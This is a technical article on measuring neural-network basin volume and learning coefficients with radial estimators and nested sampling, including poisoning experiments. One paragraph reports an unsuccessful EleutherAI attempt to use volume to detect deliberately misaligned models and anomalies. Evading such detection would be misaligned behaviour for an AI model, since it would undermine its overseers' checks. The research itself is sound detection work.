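This formula measures only the star-shaped neighbourhood of the minimum, meaning the points that can be reached from the minimum in a straight line without crossing the threshold. A bowl is star-shaped around its lowest point, and the cross from the first section is star-shaped around its centre. A curved valley is not star-shaped, because a straight line along it crosses the threshold where the valley bends.

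*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* works out by hand a case in which two weights x and y should have the product 1. The near-optimal region is where xy lies between 1 − s and 1 + s. This region follows a hyperbola and has infinite area, but when s = 0.2, the part that straight lines from (1, 1) can reach without leaving the region has an area of only 0.68.

The paper does not discuss what its formula implies for the exponent. At s = 0.02 the reachable area is 0.022, about 31 times smaller, so it falls roughly as s^(3/2), while the area of the whole region inside a fixed box falls only as s. If the loss is (xy − 1)², then s = √ε and the two exponents in ε are 3/4 and 1/2. After a step t, a straight line along the valley is a distance proportional to t² from the curved floor, so the squared error along the line grows as t⁴, even though the loss is constant along the floor. If the floor bends along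 every flat direction, even measuring the radius exactly in every direction would give an exponent of d₁/2 + (d − d₁)/4, which is the upper bound from the Hessian rank and can be far above λ.

In the same example, the reachable area is equal at every point of the hyperbola xy = 1, because multiplying x by α and dividing y by α maps straight lines to straight lines and preserves area. The paper does not establish whether the equality holds in higher dimensions. For a ReLU unit, multiplying the incoming parameters by α and dividing the outgoing ones by α multiplies the star-shaped volume by α raised to the number of incoming parameters minus the number of outgoing ones. Rescaling a unit with 785 incoming and 128 outgoing parameters by ten therefore multiplies the volume by 10^657 without changing the function the network computes.

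### The first measurements

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, used the radial estimator to study why training finds networks that do well on new data, even though there are other networks that fit the training data but fail elsewhere. They called the low-loss region a basin. In physics, the word instead refers to all the points from which steepest descent leads to the same minimum, however high they start, as in *Perspective* by Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017).

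Huang and colleagues produced bad minima by poisoning the loss with a second term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of examples. On photographs of house numbers, a normally trained network classified 97.1% of test images correctly and a poisoned one 28.2%, though both classified every training image correctly. They then measured the radius at which the loss reached 0.1 along 3,000 random directions from each minimum. The estimated volumes of the good networks' basins were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those of the bad ones.

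A difference in radius of only 9% is enough to produce such a gap in a network with 269,722 parameters, the size of the one trained on another image set.

### KL neighbourhoods and a Gaussian measure

Scherlis and Belrose kept the radial idea but changed both the function that defines the region and the measure used to compute its volume. Huang and colleagues had used the loss, so their region contained any reachable network that fitted the data. Scherlis and Belrose mostly used the average KL divergence from the trained network's predictions to the altered network's. This requires inputs but no labels. Because it is a much stricter condition than low loss, they expected the regions to be more compact and closer to star-shaped. However, the ReLU rescaling described above leaves the KL divergence at zero, so curved valleys remain.

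Some rays never end, such as those along the weights of the unused pixels in the digits data. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each ray by the Gaussian density ρ of the initial weights, replacing r^d with

d · ∫₀^r ρ(w\* + t·u) t^(d−1) dt

This stays finite even when r is infinite. For large d the integrand has a very sharp peak, so they expand its logarithm to second order and integrate the resulting Gaussian. They estimate that the error is smaller than floating-point rounding error.

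*Hessian and Basin volume*, an online introduction to the subject, explains that without such a weighting, the quantity being estimated is infinite, and the median estimate keeps rising as the number of directions grows.

### Why nearly every estimate is too small

The radial estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over all possible draws of directions is exactly the star-shaped volume. But Scherlis and Belrose found that its estimate is "with high probability, millions of orders of magnitude too small."

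Consider an ellipsoid with half-widths R₁, …, R_d. The radius in direction u satisfies

1/r(u)² = u₁²/R₁² + … + u_d²/R_d²

In high dimensions, a random direction has a small component along every axis, with each uᵢ² around 1/d. The right-hand side is then close to the average of 1/Rᵢ², so r² is close to the harmonic mean of the squared half-widths. But the volume, ω·R₁R₂…R_d, is that of a ball whose squared radius is the geometric mean of the squared half-widths. The harmonic mean is never larger than the geometric mean, and short axes reduce it much more than they reduce the geometric mean.

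In an ellipsoidal basin with 1,000 axes, half with half-width 1 and half with half-width 10, the geometric mean of the half-widths is 3.16, but a typical ray from the center has length 1.41. Volume scales with the thousandth power of length, so a typical estimate is about 352 orders of magnitude too small. The missing volume lies along rays with about 99% of their squared length in the 500 long axes, and the chance of drawing such a ray uniformly at random is roughly one in 10^350.

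For a quadratic loss, the harmonic mean amounts to using the average curvature, which is the trace of the Hessian divided by d, but the true volume depends on the determinant, the product of the curvatures. The main objection in the post *Hessian and Basin volume* is that, with any feasible number of directions, the radial method tracks something close to the trace rather than the determinant. The post tests this in simulations.

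The scatter between directions gives little warning. For an ellipsoid, a single direction's log-estimate has a variance of about

d²/(2(d + 2)) · Var(h)/mean(h)²

where the variance and mean are taken over the Hessian eigenvalues. (Scherlis and Belrose print d³ where expanding their own previous line gives d².) In the example the standard deviation is 22 nats, or 9.5 orders of magnitude, so the estimates agree with one another far better than any of them agrees with the truth. Averaging a million directions would raise the result by about 45 orders of magnitude and leave some 300 missing.

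With a spread-out spectrum, the standard deviation grows as √d and the shortfall as d, so the problem gets worse as the network gets larger. Neural networks often have a few very large eigenvalues, which also increase the standard deviation. If one eigenvalue accounted for nearly the whole trace, the standard deviation would be of order d. That may be why Scherlis and Belrose saw individual estimates vary over thousands or millions of orders of magnitude.

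Although V̂ is an unbiased estimator of V, the average of log V̂ is lower than log V unless V̂ never varies, by Jensen's inequality. This is how an unbiased estimator can underestimate the volume so consistently, even though taking the logarithm adds no error to a single run. If log V̂ were normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gap would be σ²/2. In the ellipsoid example, this formula gives 104 orders of magnitude, less than a third of the actual gap, because the rare large values are even more extreme than a normal distribution allows.

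### Larger estimates are better ones

Underestimation has one convenient side. V̂ is never negative and its mean is V, so Markov's inequality gives

P( V̂ ≥ c·V ) ≤ 1/c

for any c > 1. The chance of overestimating by a factor of 10^100 is at most 10^−100. Since the volumes in question span millions of orders of magnitude, an error of 100 orders upwards would hardly show on a plot. Each estimate is in effect a very safe lower bound on the star-shaped volume, and of two estimates of the same volume, the larger is almost certainly the more accurate.

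Researchers can therefore try different sampling schemes and keep the largest estimate. Choosing the largest from 100 schemes makes an overestimate at most 100 times as likely.

The guarantee gives a lower bound on each volume separately. The slope and any comparison of two basins are differences of log-volumes, and subtracting one lower bound from another does not bound the difference. Suppose a basin has 1,000 axes, half with curvature 1 and half with curvature 0.01, and another has curvature 0.2 along every axis. The first basin is larger by about 150 orders of magnitude, but a typical radial estimate makes it smaller by about 200 orders of magnitude because its average curvature is higher.

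### Preconditioners

To recover more of the volume, Scherlis and Belrose sample flat directions more often and then correct for doing so. They draw a uniform direction u, multiply it by a matrix P with determinant one, and measure the radius along v = Pu. The estimate becomes

V̂ = ω · average of [ r(v/|v|) / |v| ]^d

This is the original estimator in stretched coordinates. The stretch has determinant one, so it preserves volume. The estimator is therefore still unbiased, and the Markov bound still holds.

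For a quadratic loss, the ideal P is proportional to H^(−1/2), which scales each axis in proportion to the ellipsoid's half-width along it. The ellipsoid becomes a ball in the new coordinates, so every ray gives the same volume estimate and one direction is enough. The computed Hessian of a real network has zero and slightly negative eigenvalues, so Scherlis and Belrose took their absolute values and added a small constant to keep the matrix usable. To reduce computation, they also tried using only the Hessian's diagonal, computed exactly or with a fast approximation called HesScale. For larger networks, they used the running average of each parameter's squared gradient that Adam, a popular form of gradient descent, keeps during training. This average tends to be larger for parameters with higher curvature.

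Scherlis and Belrose compared these choices on a network of 4,810 parameters. For each preconditioner, they used 3,000 directions and tuned the added constant to get the largest estimate. The full Hessian barely improved on uniform directions, while its exact diagonal, HesScale and Adam's squared gradients all did much better, and about equally well. Nobody has explained this difference, though Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the directions that are flattest at the minimum are slightly misaligned with the longest directions of the region. They add that it is unclear why restricting P to the coordinate axes should help so much.

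The difficulty also appears when the distance is fixed in advance. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that only a small set of directions may keep the loss low at a given radius. It addresses this by building the known effect of a penalty on large weights into the sampling distribution, then refining the samples in stages.

### Results on three networks

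Scherlis and Belrose ran the estimator on networks of very different sizes. Unless noted otherwise, they used 100 directions and a threshold of 0.01 nats of KL divergence.

| Network | Parameters | Held-out data for the average KL |
|---|---|---|
| Small network for handwritten digits | 4,810 | 773 images |
| ConvNeXt Atto variant, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 | 3.4 million | 1,024 images |
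| Pythia 31M, a language model | 31 million | 20 texts, 10,926 tokens |

Even with 4,810 parameters, the estimate, which averages over N directions, was almost equal to its largest term divided by N, because a ray 1% longer than another counts about 6 × 10²⁰ times as much at that dimension.

For Pythia 31M, the estimated probability was about one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), as given in the first section. With 1,000 directions, the Adam preconditioner raised the estimate by several standard deviations of the uniform samples, a gap too large to close by drawing more uniform samples. Scherlis and Belrose had no trusted value to compare the estimate with, but they suggest that a slower calculation combining Langevin sampling at a series of temperatures could provide one.

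During training, the volume around Pythia fell sharply at first and then smoothly. The preconditioned and uniform estimates followed parallel curves, which is some evidence that the shortfall stays fairly constant across checkpoints.

Scherlis and Belrose repeated the poisoning experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The poisoned network finished with the smaller volume, with and without the preconditioner. But it had the larger volume for much of training and dropped below the normal network only around step 30,000, when its losses on ordinary held-out images and on the poison set also began to diverge strongly. They think that poisoning at first just slows learning, and that the volume shrinks later as the network overfits. They could measure the difference in volume without access to the poisoned examples, and they also found it using clean training images, on which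 the two networks behave alike.

The uniform estimate for the normal network depended on one outlier, a ray so long that it contributed far more than all the others and nearly reached the preconditioned values. With 100 or 1,000 directions, a comparison of two basins can depend on a single random draw. The agreement between uniform and preconditioned sampling is therefore more important than the size of either gap.

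Even exact volumes would explain only part of why training avoids poisoned networks. Scherlis and Belrose write the log-odds that training ends in region A rather than region B as the sum of two terms, the log ratio of the regions' volumes and the log ratio of the average densities with which training arrives at points inside them. A modest form of the volume hypothesis is that the volume term is larger. Scherlis and Belrose measured volumes but not the density term.

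In later tests by EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose worked, the volume generally fell as networks trained on modular addition, but it did not predict which networks would learn to generalise. Networks with ReLU activations had volumes similar to those with GELU, a smoother activation, yet more of the GELU networks generalised.

In 2025, EleutherAI also tried to use the volume to detect misalignment and anomalies. On a benchmark that included models deliberately trained to be misaligned, random changes to the weights affected the misaligned models' behaviour slightly less than the aligned models', the opposite of what the group expected. On unusual inputs, using a small volume to flag anomalies scored 0.38, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best other method scored 0.76. The group said it had no plans to continue this line of research. The estimator may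 be inaccurate, the volume may not track such behaviour, or both, and the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Volume against dataset size

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* studies how volumes change when the extra training data is correct instead of poisoned. Its experiments use the radial estimator with the ordinary training loss, a threshold of 0.1, and 500 directions per estimate. With about 100 steps along each ray, estimating one volume takes about 50,000 passes over the dataset.

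The method also scales the random change to each weight by the norm of the weight's layer or filter, as Huang and colleagues had done to plot loss landscapes. Without a correction like the one used with preconditioners, this scaling measures volume in different units for each layer. It reduces the problem of rescaled weights, but the paper found the same trends without it, with more variation between runs.

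Poisoning again made the basins smaller, usually even when only about 3% of the training set was wrongly labelled. More surprisingly, so did adding correctly labelled data. Networks were trained on different amounts of MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and their volumes were all measured using the loss on a small subset. The network trained on that subset alone had the largest basin, although networks trained on more data also fit the subset and generalised much better (97.7% test accuracy with all 60,000 images, 67.5% with 60). A large volume therefore doesn't guarantee good generalisation when data is scarce. The result still fits the volume hypothesis as an account of what training finds, since training on the subset leads to the larger basin.

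This ordering held for all the image datasets. On a two-dimensional spiral problem and on modular arithmetic, networks trained on enough data sometimes ended up in smaller basins than networks trained on more data. These differences were comparable to the variation between random seeds. The paper suggests that many small basins could together occupy more space than a few large ones.

When each network's volume is measured on its own training set, the image experiments follow a power law over three orders of magnitude in n:

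r_max ∝ n^α

Here r_max is the length of the longest of the 500 rays, which almost entirely determines the estimate. For a fully connected network on MNIST, α was −0.18. This network has 235,146 parameters, so the fit implies that the volume shrinks by a factor of about 10^43,000 when the amount of data increases tenfold. On CIFAR-10, α was −0.34 for a fully connected network and −0.23 for a convolutional network, which is better suited to images.

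The estimated exponent α depends on the threshold and the layer scaling. For the MNIST network, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 changed α from −0.18 to −0.26, and dropping the layer scaling changed it to −0.09. Using 50 random directions instead of 500 gave −0.19, close to the original value, but this is little evidence that the estimate is accurate, because both samples miss the rare flat directions.

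### Whether the slope gives λ

Scherlis and Belrose also varied the threshold, which is necessary for estimating λ. On Pythia 31M, the plot of log-volume against log-threshold was close to a straight line with slope d/2, the value for a bowl with no flat directions. The slope on ConvNeXt was similar for thresholds between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² nats. At 10⁻⁶ nats, the volume estimate for the poisoned network suddenly collapsed because rounding error kept the binary search from converging. At very loose thresholds, 10 nats or more on Pythia, the preconditioner began to give smaller estimates than uniform sampling.

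A slope of d/2 conflicts with Langevin estimates, which are well below it. Scherlis and Belrose suggest this may be because the KL divergence is less degenerate than the training loss, or because the Gaussian measure cuts off the flat directions.

A simpler reason follows from the formula of the estimator, though it is an inference and not a published result. Fix the directions u₁, …, u_N and let ε shrink. Close to the minimum, the excess loss at distance t along direction uᵢ is about aᵢt^k, where k is the order of the lowest non-constant term in the loss's power series. A random direction has the same k as any other, with probability one, because the directions along which that term vanishes have measure zero. So

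r(uᵢ) ≈ (ε/aᵢ)^(1/k), and V̂ ≈ ε^(d/k) · ω · average of aᵢ^(−d/k)

The average no longer depends on ε, and the slope is d/k. If the Hessian has even one positive eigenvalue, then k = 2 and the slope is d/2, even if all the other eigenvalues are zero. A fixed preconditioner changes the directions and multiplies each term by a constant, so it doesn't change the slope. A smooth density such as the Gaussian doesn't change the slope either, because it is nearly constant close to the minimum.

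The true exponent can't exceed d/k. The excess loss is at most a constant times |w − w\*|^k, so the region contains a ball of radius proportional to ε^(1/k), whose volume shrinks as ε^(d/k). With a fixed set of directions, the radial slope tends to d/k, so it gives no information about the flat directions beyond the value of k.

The smallest example is the loss x² on the unit disc, where the second weight y has no effect. The near-optimal region is a strip of half-width √ε with an area of about 4√ε, so λ = 1/2. The strip is convex, so straight lines from the origin reach all of it. The table uses 1,000 evenly spaced angles between the two axes, and the closest to the flat y-axis is 0.045° away from it.

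| ε | True area | Radial estimate | Slope of the estimate since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.399 | 0.399 | |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0.50 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.00400 | 0.00433 | 0.48 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 4.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.28 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.92 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.28 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.00 |

Half of the strip's area comes from rays that reach the edge of the disc. The estimate is good as long as some of the 1,000 sampled rays reach the edge. Below ε ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁷ none of them do, so every radius shrinks as √ε and the estimated slope goes to d/2 = 1, double the true value. Sampling more directions lowers this threshold but doesn't remove it.

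In high dimensions, the method fails immediately. Suppose 100 weights lie in the unit ball, and the loss is the sum of squares of 50 of them. At ε = 0.01, a random ray reaches the edge of the ball with a probability of about 5 in 10³⁷. Any practical set of rays therefore gives a slope of 50, while λ is 25. Starting inside the region doesn't avoid the problem with random guessing, because the flat directions are about as hard to hit as the region itself.

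This explains the slope on Pythia without assuming anything about how degenerate the model is, provided that the KL divergence grows quadratically along typical rays. The other two reasons explain it less well. A KL cost can be degenerate too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) estimates the exponent of a KL cost on an eight-dimensional subspace, and lists 4 for a regular minimum, 2 for a purely quartic one and 0 for a flat one. Ji and colleagues also used a KL cost on the larger Pythia-1B and found no plateau in the number of directions that count.

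Pythia 31M allows a more direct check. Its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, but the KL is averaged over a text of only 10,926 tokens. At least 39,000 tokens never appear in the text, so their input embeddings don't affect the average KL. At 256 numbers per token, these embeddings make up about 10 million of the model's 31 million parameters. Parameters with no effect add nothing to λ, so the true exponent for this average KL is at most half of the remaining 21 million, or about 10.5 million. The measured slope of d/2 is higher, at about 15.5 million.

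The Gaussian measure can't make up the difference, because a smooth positive density leaves λ unchanged. At finite thresholds, the Gaussian lowers the slope, if anything. If the initial weights have standard deviation σ and the loss grows quadratically along each ray, the slope for uniform directions is roughly (d − r²/σ²)/2, where r is the length of the rays. A slope within 10% of d/2 therefore means that the rays are shorter than a third of σ√d, too short for the Gaussian to have much effect.

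At looser thresholds the radial slope can differ from d/2, but that doesn't make it a better guide to λ. The two fits for the MNIST network in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* imply that the slope between losses of 0.01 and 0.1 rises by about 0.08d for every tenfold increase in data, possibly because the thresholds are absolute losses. A network trained on more data may have a higher loss at its minimum, which puts the minimum closer to the 0.01 threshold and steepens the apparent slope.

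Computing the curvatures avoids the search for flat directions. When the Hessian is singular, *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) replaces the determinant in the ellipsoid formula with the product of the nonzero eigenvalues, which leaves the flat symmetry directions out of the volume. The power of ε should then be half the number of nonzero eigenvalues. *Hessian and Basin volume* instead adds a constant, based on the strength of weight decay and the width of the initial distribution, to every eigenvalue. If that constant does not depend on ε, every axis counts as curved and the power is d/2 again.

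Making the added constant proportional to ε fixes this. If s is the width allowed along a flat axis, adding 2ε/s² to each eigenvalue gives the local slope

λ(ε) = ½ Σ hᵢ / (hᵢ + 2ε/s²)

Ji and colleagues applied this formula to Pythia-1B, with τr² = s²/(2ε). As ε goes to zero, its value tends to half the Hessian rank. This limit is the exact λ for a valley, but only the lower bound d₁/2 when the loss grows quartically along some of the directions where the Hessian is zero.

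## How nested sampling measures volume and the exponent

Random rays from a trained network almost never run along the flat directions that hold most of its basin's volume. Instead of rays, nested sampling uses a set of points spread over the whole region below a loss ceiling. It lowers the ceiling a little at a time and estimates the remaining volume from the number of points it has discarded. John Skilling devised it to compute marginal likelihoods, and his *Nested Sampling for General Bayesian Computation* (2006) gives the full account.

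### The algorithm

The method needs a measure whose total is one. For a network, we use the distribution of the initial weights, as in the first section. "Uniform" below means uniform with respect to this measure.

1. Draw N points at random from the measure. These are the live points.
2. Find the live point with the highest loss. Record that loss as the new ceiling and discard the point.
3. Draw a replacement at random from the region below the new ceiling.
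4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the ceiling reaches the lowest threshold of interest.

Each round needs only one new point, because the N − 1 remaining points are already random draws from the region below the new ceiling. Drawing that point is hard, and in high dimensions it requires a random walk that rejects every move above the ceiling. The statistics below assume that each replacement is a perfect, independent draw.

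Nested sampling discards points based only on the order of their losses, so taking the square root or logarithm of every loss would not change which points it discards or in what order.

### Counting the volume

For any live point, let x be the fraction of the current region's volume that has a lower loss than that point. If the point is drawn uniformly from the region, x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the loss. The discarded point has the largest x of the N live points. This x is below s only if all N values are, which has probability s^N, so −log x exceeds y with probability e^(−Ny). For the discarded point, −log x therefore has an exponential distribution with mean and standard deviation 1/N.

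Each discarded point therefore lowers log V by 1/N on average. The steps are independent, so their means and variances add, and after i steps

log V = −i/N ± √i/N

With N = 500 live points, each step removes about 0.2% of the remaining volume, so 347 steps halve it. The target region in the first section's 100-dimensional cube holds about two parts in 10^70 of the cube's volume, or e^(−160.6). Nested sampling reaches this region in about 80,000 steps and estimates log V to within 0.57 nats, a factor of 1.8 in V.

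Even a single live point gives a usable answer. Skilling ran nested sampling with one live point on a ten-dimensional Gaussian likelihood of width 0.01 inside a ball of radius 1. The run gave a log marginal likelihood of −42.7 ± 5.5, and the true value was −37.81. With N live points, the error falls as 1/√N and the work to reach a given volume grows in proportion to N. That work is easy to split between computers, because Skilling shows that merging several runs into one list sorted by loss gives the same statistics as a single run with all their live points.

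### One run, every temperature

A finished run is a list of ceilings ε₁, ε₂, … with estimated volumes e^(−1/N), e^(−2/N), … . Plotting one against the other gives V(ε) at every threshold the run passed through. The same list gives the marginal likelihood, because a sum over thin shells of nearly constant loss can replace the integral over all the weights:

Z(τ) ≈ Σ e^(−τεᵢ) · (Vᵢ₋₁ − Vᵢ)

Here τ is the inverse temperature, as in the formula for q in the second section. Setting τ = n gives the marginal likelihood for n data points, apart from the factor e^(−nL(w\*)). The run does not use τ, so the same sampled points work for any value of τ.

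Physicists call Z the partition function and calculate energies and heat capacities from it. *Nested sampling for physical scientists* (2022) reviews this use, and *Finite-Temperature Thermodynamics of Cu(100) Oxidation* (2026) obtains the full temperature dependence of an oxidized copper surface from a single run. For a pure power law, Z(τ) is exactly proportional to τ^(−λ), and the average excess loss at inverse temperature τ is λ/τ. One nested sampling run therefore gives the same average as a perfect Langevin chain at every τ for which the ceilings go well below λ/τ.

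Deciding when to stop nested sampling is a judgement when computing a marginal likelihood. Skilling concedes that no test on the samples can rule out a tiny region further in with a likelihood high enough to dominate the sum. Measuring V(ε) avoids this problem because the user picks the lowest threshold in advance and stops there.

### The exponent from uniform points

The live points also give λ directly. The argument is a short derivation from the power law and has nothing specifically to do with neural networks. Take N uniform points below a ceiling ε, with excess losses ℓ₁, …, ℓ_N. If V is a pure power law, the chance that a point's excess loss is below s is

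V(s)/V(ε) = (s/ε)^λ

Now let y = log(ε/ℓ). The chance that y exceeds t is e^(−λt), so y has an exponential distribution with rate λ and mean 1/λ. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the rate is one over the average:

λ̂ = N / [ log(ε/ℓ₁) + … + log(ε/ℓ_N) ]

The constant c cancels, and the formula does not involve the dimension d. The relative error is about 1/√N, so 500 points give λ to within 4.5% whether λ is 3 or a million. Using N − 1 instead of N in the numerator removes a small upward bias. If V is not a pure power law, λ̂ is a local slope just below the ceiling and has the logarithmic bias and other faults of local slopes.

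Statisticians know this formula as the Hill estimator, which they use for the exponent of a power-law tail, such as that of very large insurance claims. Here the tail is that of 1/ℓ. Skilling has a close relative, a formula for the slope of log-volume against log-likelihood across r steps of a run. Since only the order of the losses matters, 1/ℓ can stand in for the likelihood, and the formula becomes

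λ̂ = (r/N) / log(εᵢ₋ᵣ/εᵢ)

with relative error 1/√r. It uses points discarded on the way down, where the Hill formula uses the live points at one moment.

**Where the points lie.** With λ = 3, a typical excess loss is about 28% below the ceiling. With λ = 10⁶ it is one part in a million below, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional region is next to its boundary. The estimate then reduces to

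λ̂ ≈ ε / (average gap between the ceiling and the points' losses)

and the gaps are tiny. At ε = 0.01 nats the average gap is 10⁻⁸, so most of the points would tie if the loss were stored in single precision. The loss also has to be an average over the same examples at every point, since the noise from drawing a fresh batch each time would swamp a gap of 10⁻⁸. So the error of 1/√N holds in any dimension, but the arithmetic needed to achieve it gets more demanding as λ grows.

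### How many steps

Lowering the ceiling by a factor of 100 lowers log V by λ · ln 100, or about 4.6λ nats. Each nat takes N steps, so the descent takes about 4.6λN steps.

| N = 500 | λ = 3 | λ = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to lower the ceiling 100-fold | 6,900 | 2.3 billion |
| Relative error in λ from the whole descent | 1.2% | 0.002% |
| Relative error in λ from 500 points below one ceiling | 4.5% | 4.5% |

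Each step draws a new point, which takes many evaluations of the loss, so 2.3 billion steps is infeasible for a large network. That many steps would also give far more precision than anyone needs. A descent shows how the slope changes with the threshold, but a few separate ceilings with 500 points each would show that too.

Measuring an absolute volume, by contrast, requires starting from the whole prior, because V(ε) is a fraction of it. Scherlis and Belrose estimate a log volume of −830 million nats for Pythia 31M. Reaching that volume with 500 live points would take about 4 × 10^11 replacements, which is infeasible, even though the statistical error would be only 1,300 nats.

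Estimating the exponent doesn't require this descent, because the exponent depends only on how the volume changes around one loss threshold. An experimenter can start at the trained network, set the threshold slightly above its loss, let a random walk spread through the region below that threshold, and apply the Hill formula to widely separated positions along the walk.

With this shortcut, a walk from one network covers only the part of the region it has had time to reach, whereas the survivors of a descent from the prior are already spread over the region in the right proportions. This restriction is partly useful for estimating a local learning coefficient, because a descent from the prior measures everything below the ceiling, including basins unrelated to the network in question, unless the measure is first confined to a ball around that network.

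### Abrupt transitions

Most other ways of computing Z work through temperature. They sample with weights e^(−τ·loss) and raise τ in small steps from zero, which is called annealing. At inverse temperature τ, the samples gather where the pull towards low loss balances the larger volume at high loss, which is near the excess loss where

λ(ε)/ε = τ

For a power law, the left side rises steadily as ε falls, so each τ picks out one loss and the samples move smoothly inwards. This fails when a wide basin has a higher minimum loss than a narrow one. V falls very steeply just above the wide basin's minimum. Below that minimum only the narrow basin is left, and the slope is suddenly gentle. The same τ then matches one loss in the wide basin and another in the narrow one, and samples do not settle at the losses in between at any temperature. Skilling compares the two to steam and water. Cullen and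 colleagues explain grokking by the same kind of jump between basins, with n in the role of τ.

Skilling's example is a line of 1,000 atoms, each in one of two states, in which long runs of atoms in the same state have high likelihood. The ordered states together outweigh the disordered ones by a factor of e^300, but an annealed sampler has only about an e^(−110) chance of finding them. Skilling's annealing run was still disordered after a trillion attempted flips. Nested sampling reached full order in about 700N steps, as the theory predicts.

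Murray, Ghahramani and colleagues, in *Nested sampling for Potts models*, compared nested sampling with annealing by estimating log Z for a 16 × 16 grid of sites. Each site takes one of q colours, and each pair of neighbours with different colours adds a penalty J. They did 100 annealing runs, each passing through 10,000 values of J. For nested sampling, they used 100 live points and swept the grid 100 times for each replacement. They tried both methods with single-site and whole-cluster updates, and took the reference value from a long run of a third method.

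| Method | 2 colours, J = 1 | 10 colours, J = 1.477 |
|---|---|---|
| Annealing, single sites | 7.1 ± 1.1 | 1.5 (failed) |
| Annealing, clusters | 7.4 ± 0.1 | 1.2 (failed) |
| Nested sampling, single sites | 7.1 ± 1.0 | 12.2 ± 2.4 |
| Nested sampling, clusters | 7.1 ± 0.7 | 14.1 ± 1.8 |
| Reference | 7.3 | 11.2 |

On the easy grid, annealing with cluster updates was by far the most precise method. On the hard grid, which is close to a transition between order and disorder, it gave no useful result. Nested sampling came within 0.4 and 1.6 error bars of the reference, which is reasonably accurate but not very precise. On a larger grid of 256 × 256 sites, Murray and colleagues ran five million cluster updates at a fixed J from an ordered start and again from a disordered one. Neither run changed phase, though both phases are typical at that J. Nested sampling passed through states that were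 part ordered and part disordered, because it holds the loss fixed, whereas annealing holds the temperature fixed.

Nested sampling still needs a way into the small region. Skilling shows this with a narrow spike of likelihood on a broad hump in 20 dimensions. When the spike is at the centre of the hump, annealing needs roughly a billion trials to find it, while nested sampling needs about 1,600 evaluations. When the spike is off to one side, the two regions separate at a ceiling where the hump is still e^35 times larger, so nested sampling would need about 10^15 live points for one to land in the spike. The plot of log-likelihood against log-volume is practically identical in the two cases, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

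Martiniani, Stevenson and colleagues (2014), in *Superposition Enhanced Nested Sampling*, describe the same failure in clusters of atoms. Once the ceiling drops below the barrier around an unvisited basin, no random walk can enter that basin. They conclude that nested sampling is often no better than conventional methods on such problems. However, *Nested sampling for materials* (2012) reports gains of orders of magnitude on some atomic clusters over parallel tempering, a method that swaps states between temperatures.

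Their remedy is to find the deep minima beforehand with an optimizer and let the live points jump into them. They set how often this happens by treating each basin as a bowl whose volume grows as the excess energy to the power κ/2, where κ is the number of vibrational directions. This is the first section's law for a regular minimum, and it would weight the basins incorrectly for a singular network. The idea of jumping into known minima still carries over, since training has already found a deep one.

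### Dimension from the spread of the likelihood

Cosmologists have a quantity that turns out to be 2λ under another name. Their models have dozens of parameters, many of which the data barely constrain, and they want to know how many the data do constrain. Handley and Lemos (2019), in *Quantifying dimensionality*, define the Bayesian model dimensionality as twice the variance of the log-likelihood over the posterior:

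d̃ = 2 · Var(log-likelihood)

Under a pure power law, d̃ = 2λ. With n data points, the posterior density of the excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1) · e^(−nε), where the first factor is the volume in a thin shell and the second is the likelihood. So nε follows a gamma distribution with shape λ, whose mean and variance are both λ. The log-likelihood is a constant minus nε, so its variance is also λ, and d̃ is twice that variance. Handley and Lemos also identify d̃ with a heat capacity, which in physics measures the number of active degrees of freedom.

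The two differ when the scaling is not a pure power law. In the table below, the last column gives Handley and Lemos's values for posteriors with one parameter, and the middle column follows from the shape of each peak.

| Posterior | 2λ from the peak | d̃ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 1 |
| Laplace, e^(−\|x\|) | 2 | 2 |
| Triangle, 1 − \|x\| | 2 | 0.5 |
| Logistic | 1 | 1.42 |
| Cauchy, 1/(1 + x²) | 1 | 6.58 |

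The Cauchy distribution has a quadratic peak like the Gaussian, but so much of its mass is in the tails that the variance reflects them more than the peak. Like the local slope, d̃ describes the loss at the scale where the posterior is concentrated, and it approaches 2λ only as the amount of data grows.

Handley and Lemos got sensible dimensions from real data using nested sampling with 1,000 live points. A measurement of the local expansion rate, which constrains one combination of six parameters, gave a dimension of 0.93 ± 0.03. The Planck satellite's data on the cosmic microwave background gave 15.84 ± 0.38 for a model with 21 parameters. *aeons* (2023) tracks the dimension during a run by inferring a temperature at each stage. On a 32-dimensional Gaussian, three definitions of that temperature gave consistent dimensions. The three temperatures disagree during a phase transition, when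 a single dimension makes the least sense.

An older measure of dimension uses the mean of the log-likelihood instead of its variance. It is twice the difference between the log-likelihood at a reference point and the posterior average of the log-likelihood. Under a power law, half of this measure is also λ if the reference is the best-fitting point. The Langevin estimate has the same form, with the trained network as the reference. Handley and Lemos object that the result depends on the reference. The measure gave a dimension of −40 for the expansion-rate data when the reference was the posterior mean. For the parameters that two surveys constrain in common, it gave 7.5 when the reference was the best-fitting point, although the surveys share only six parameters. The variance gave 3.98 ± 0.77 for the same parameters.

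The variance needs no reference and so no value for the minimum loss, a real attraction when nobody is sure that a network is at a minimum. But it is noisy. The gamma distribution gives these relative errors for 500 independent draws:

| Estimate of λ | Needs the minimum loss? | λ = 3 | λ = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform points below a ceiling | Yes | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Mean excess loss at fixed τ | Yes | 2.6% | 0.0045% |
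| Variance of the loss at fixed τ | No | 8.9% | 6.3% |

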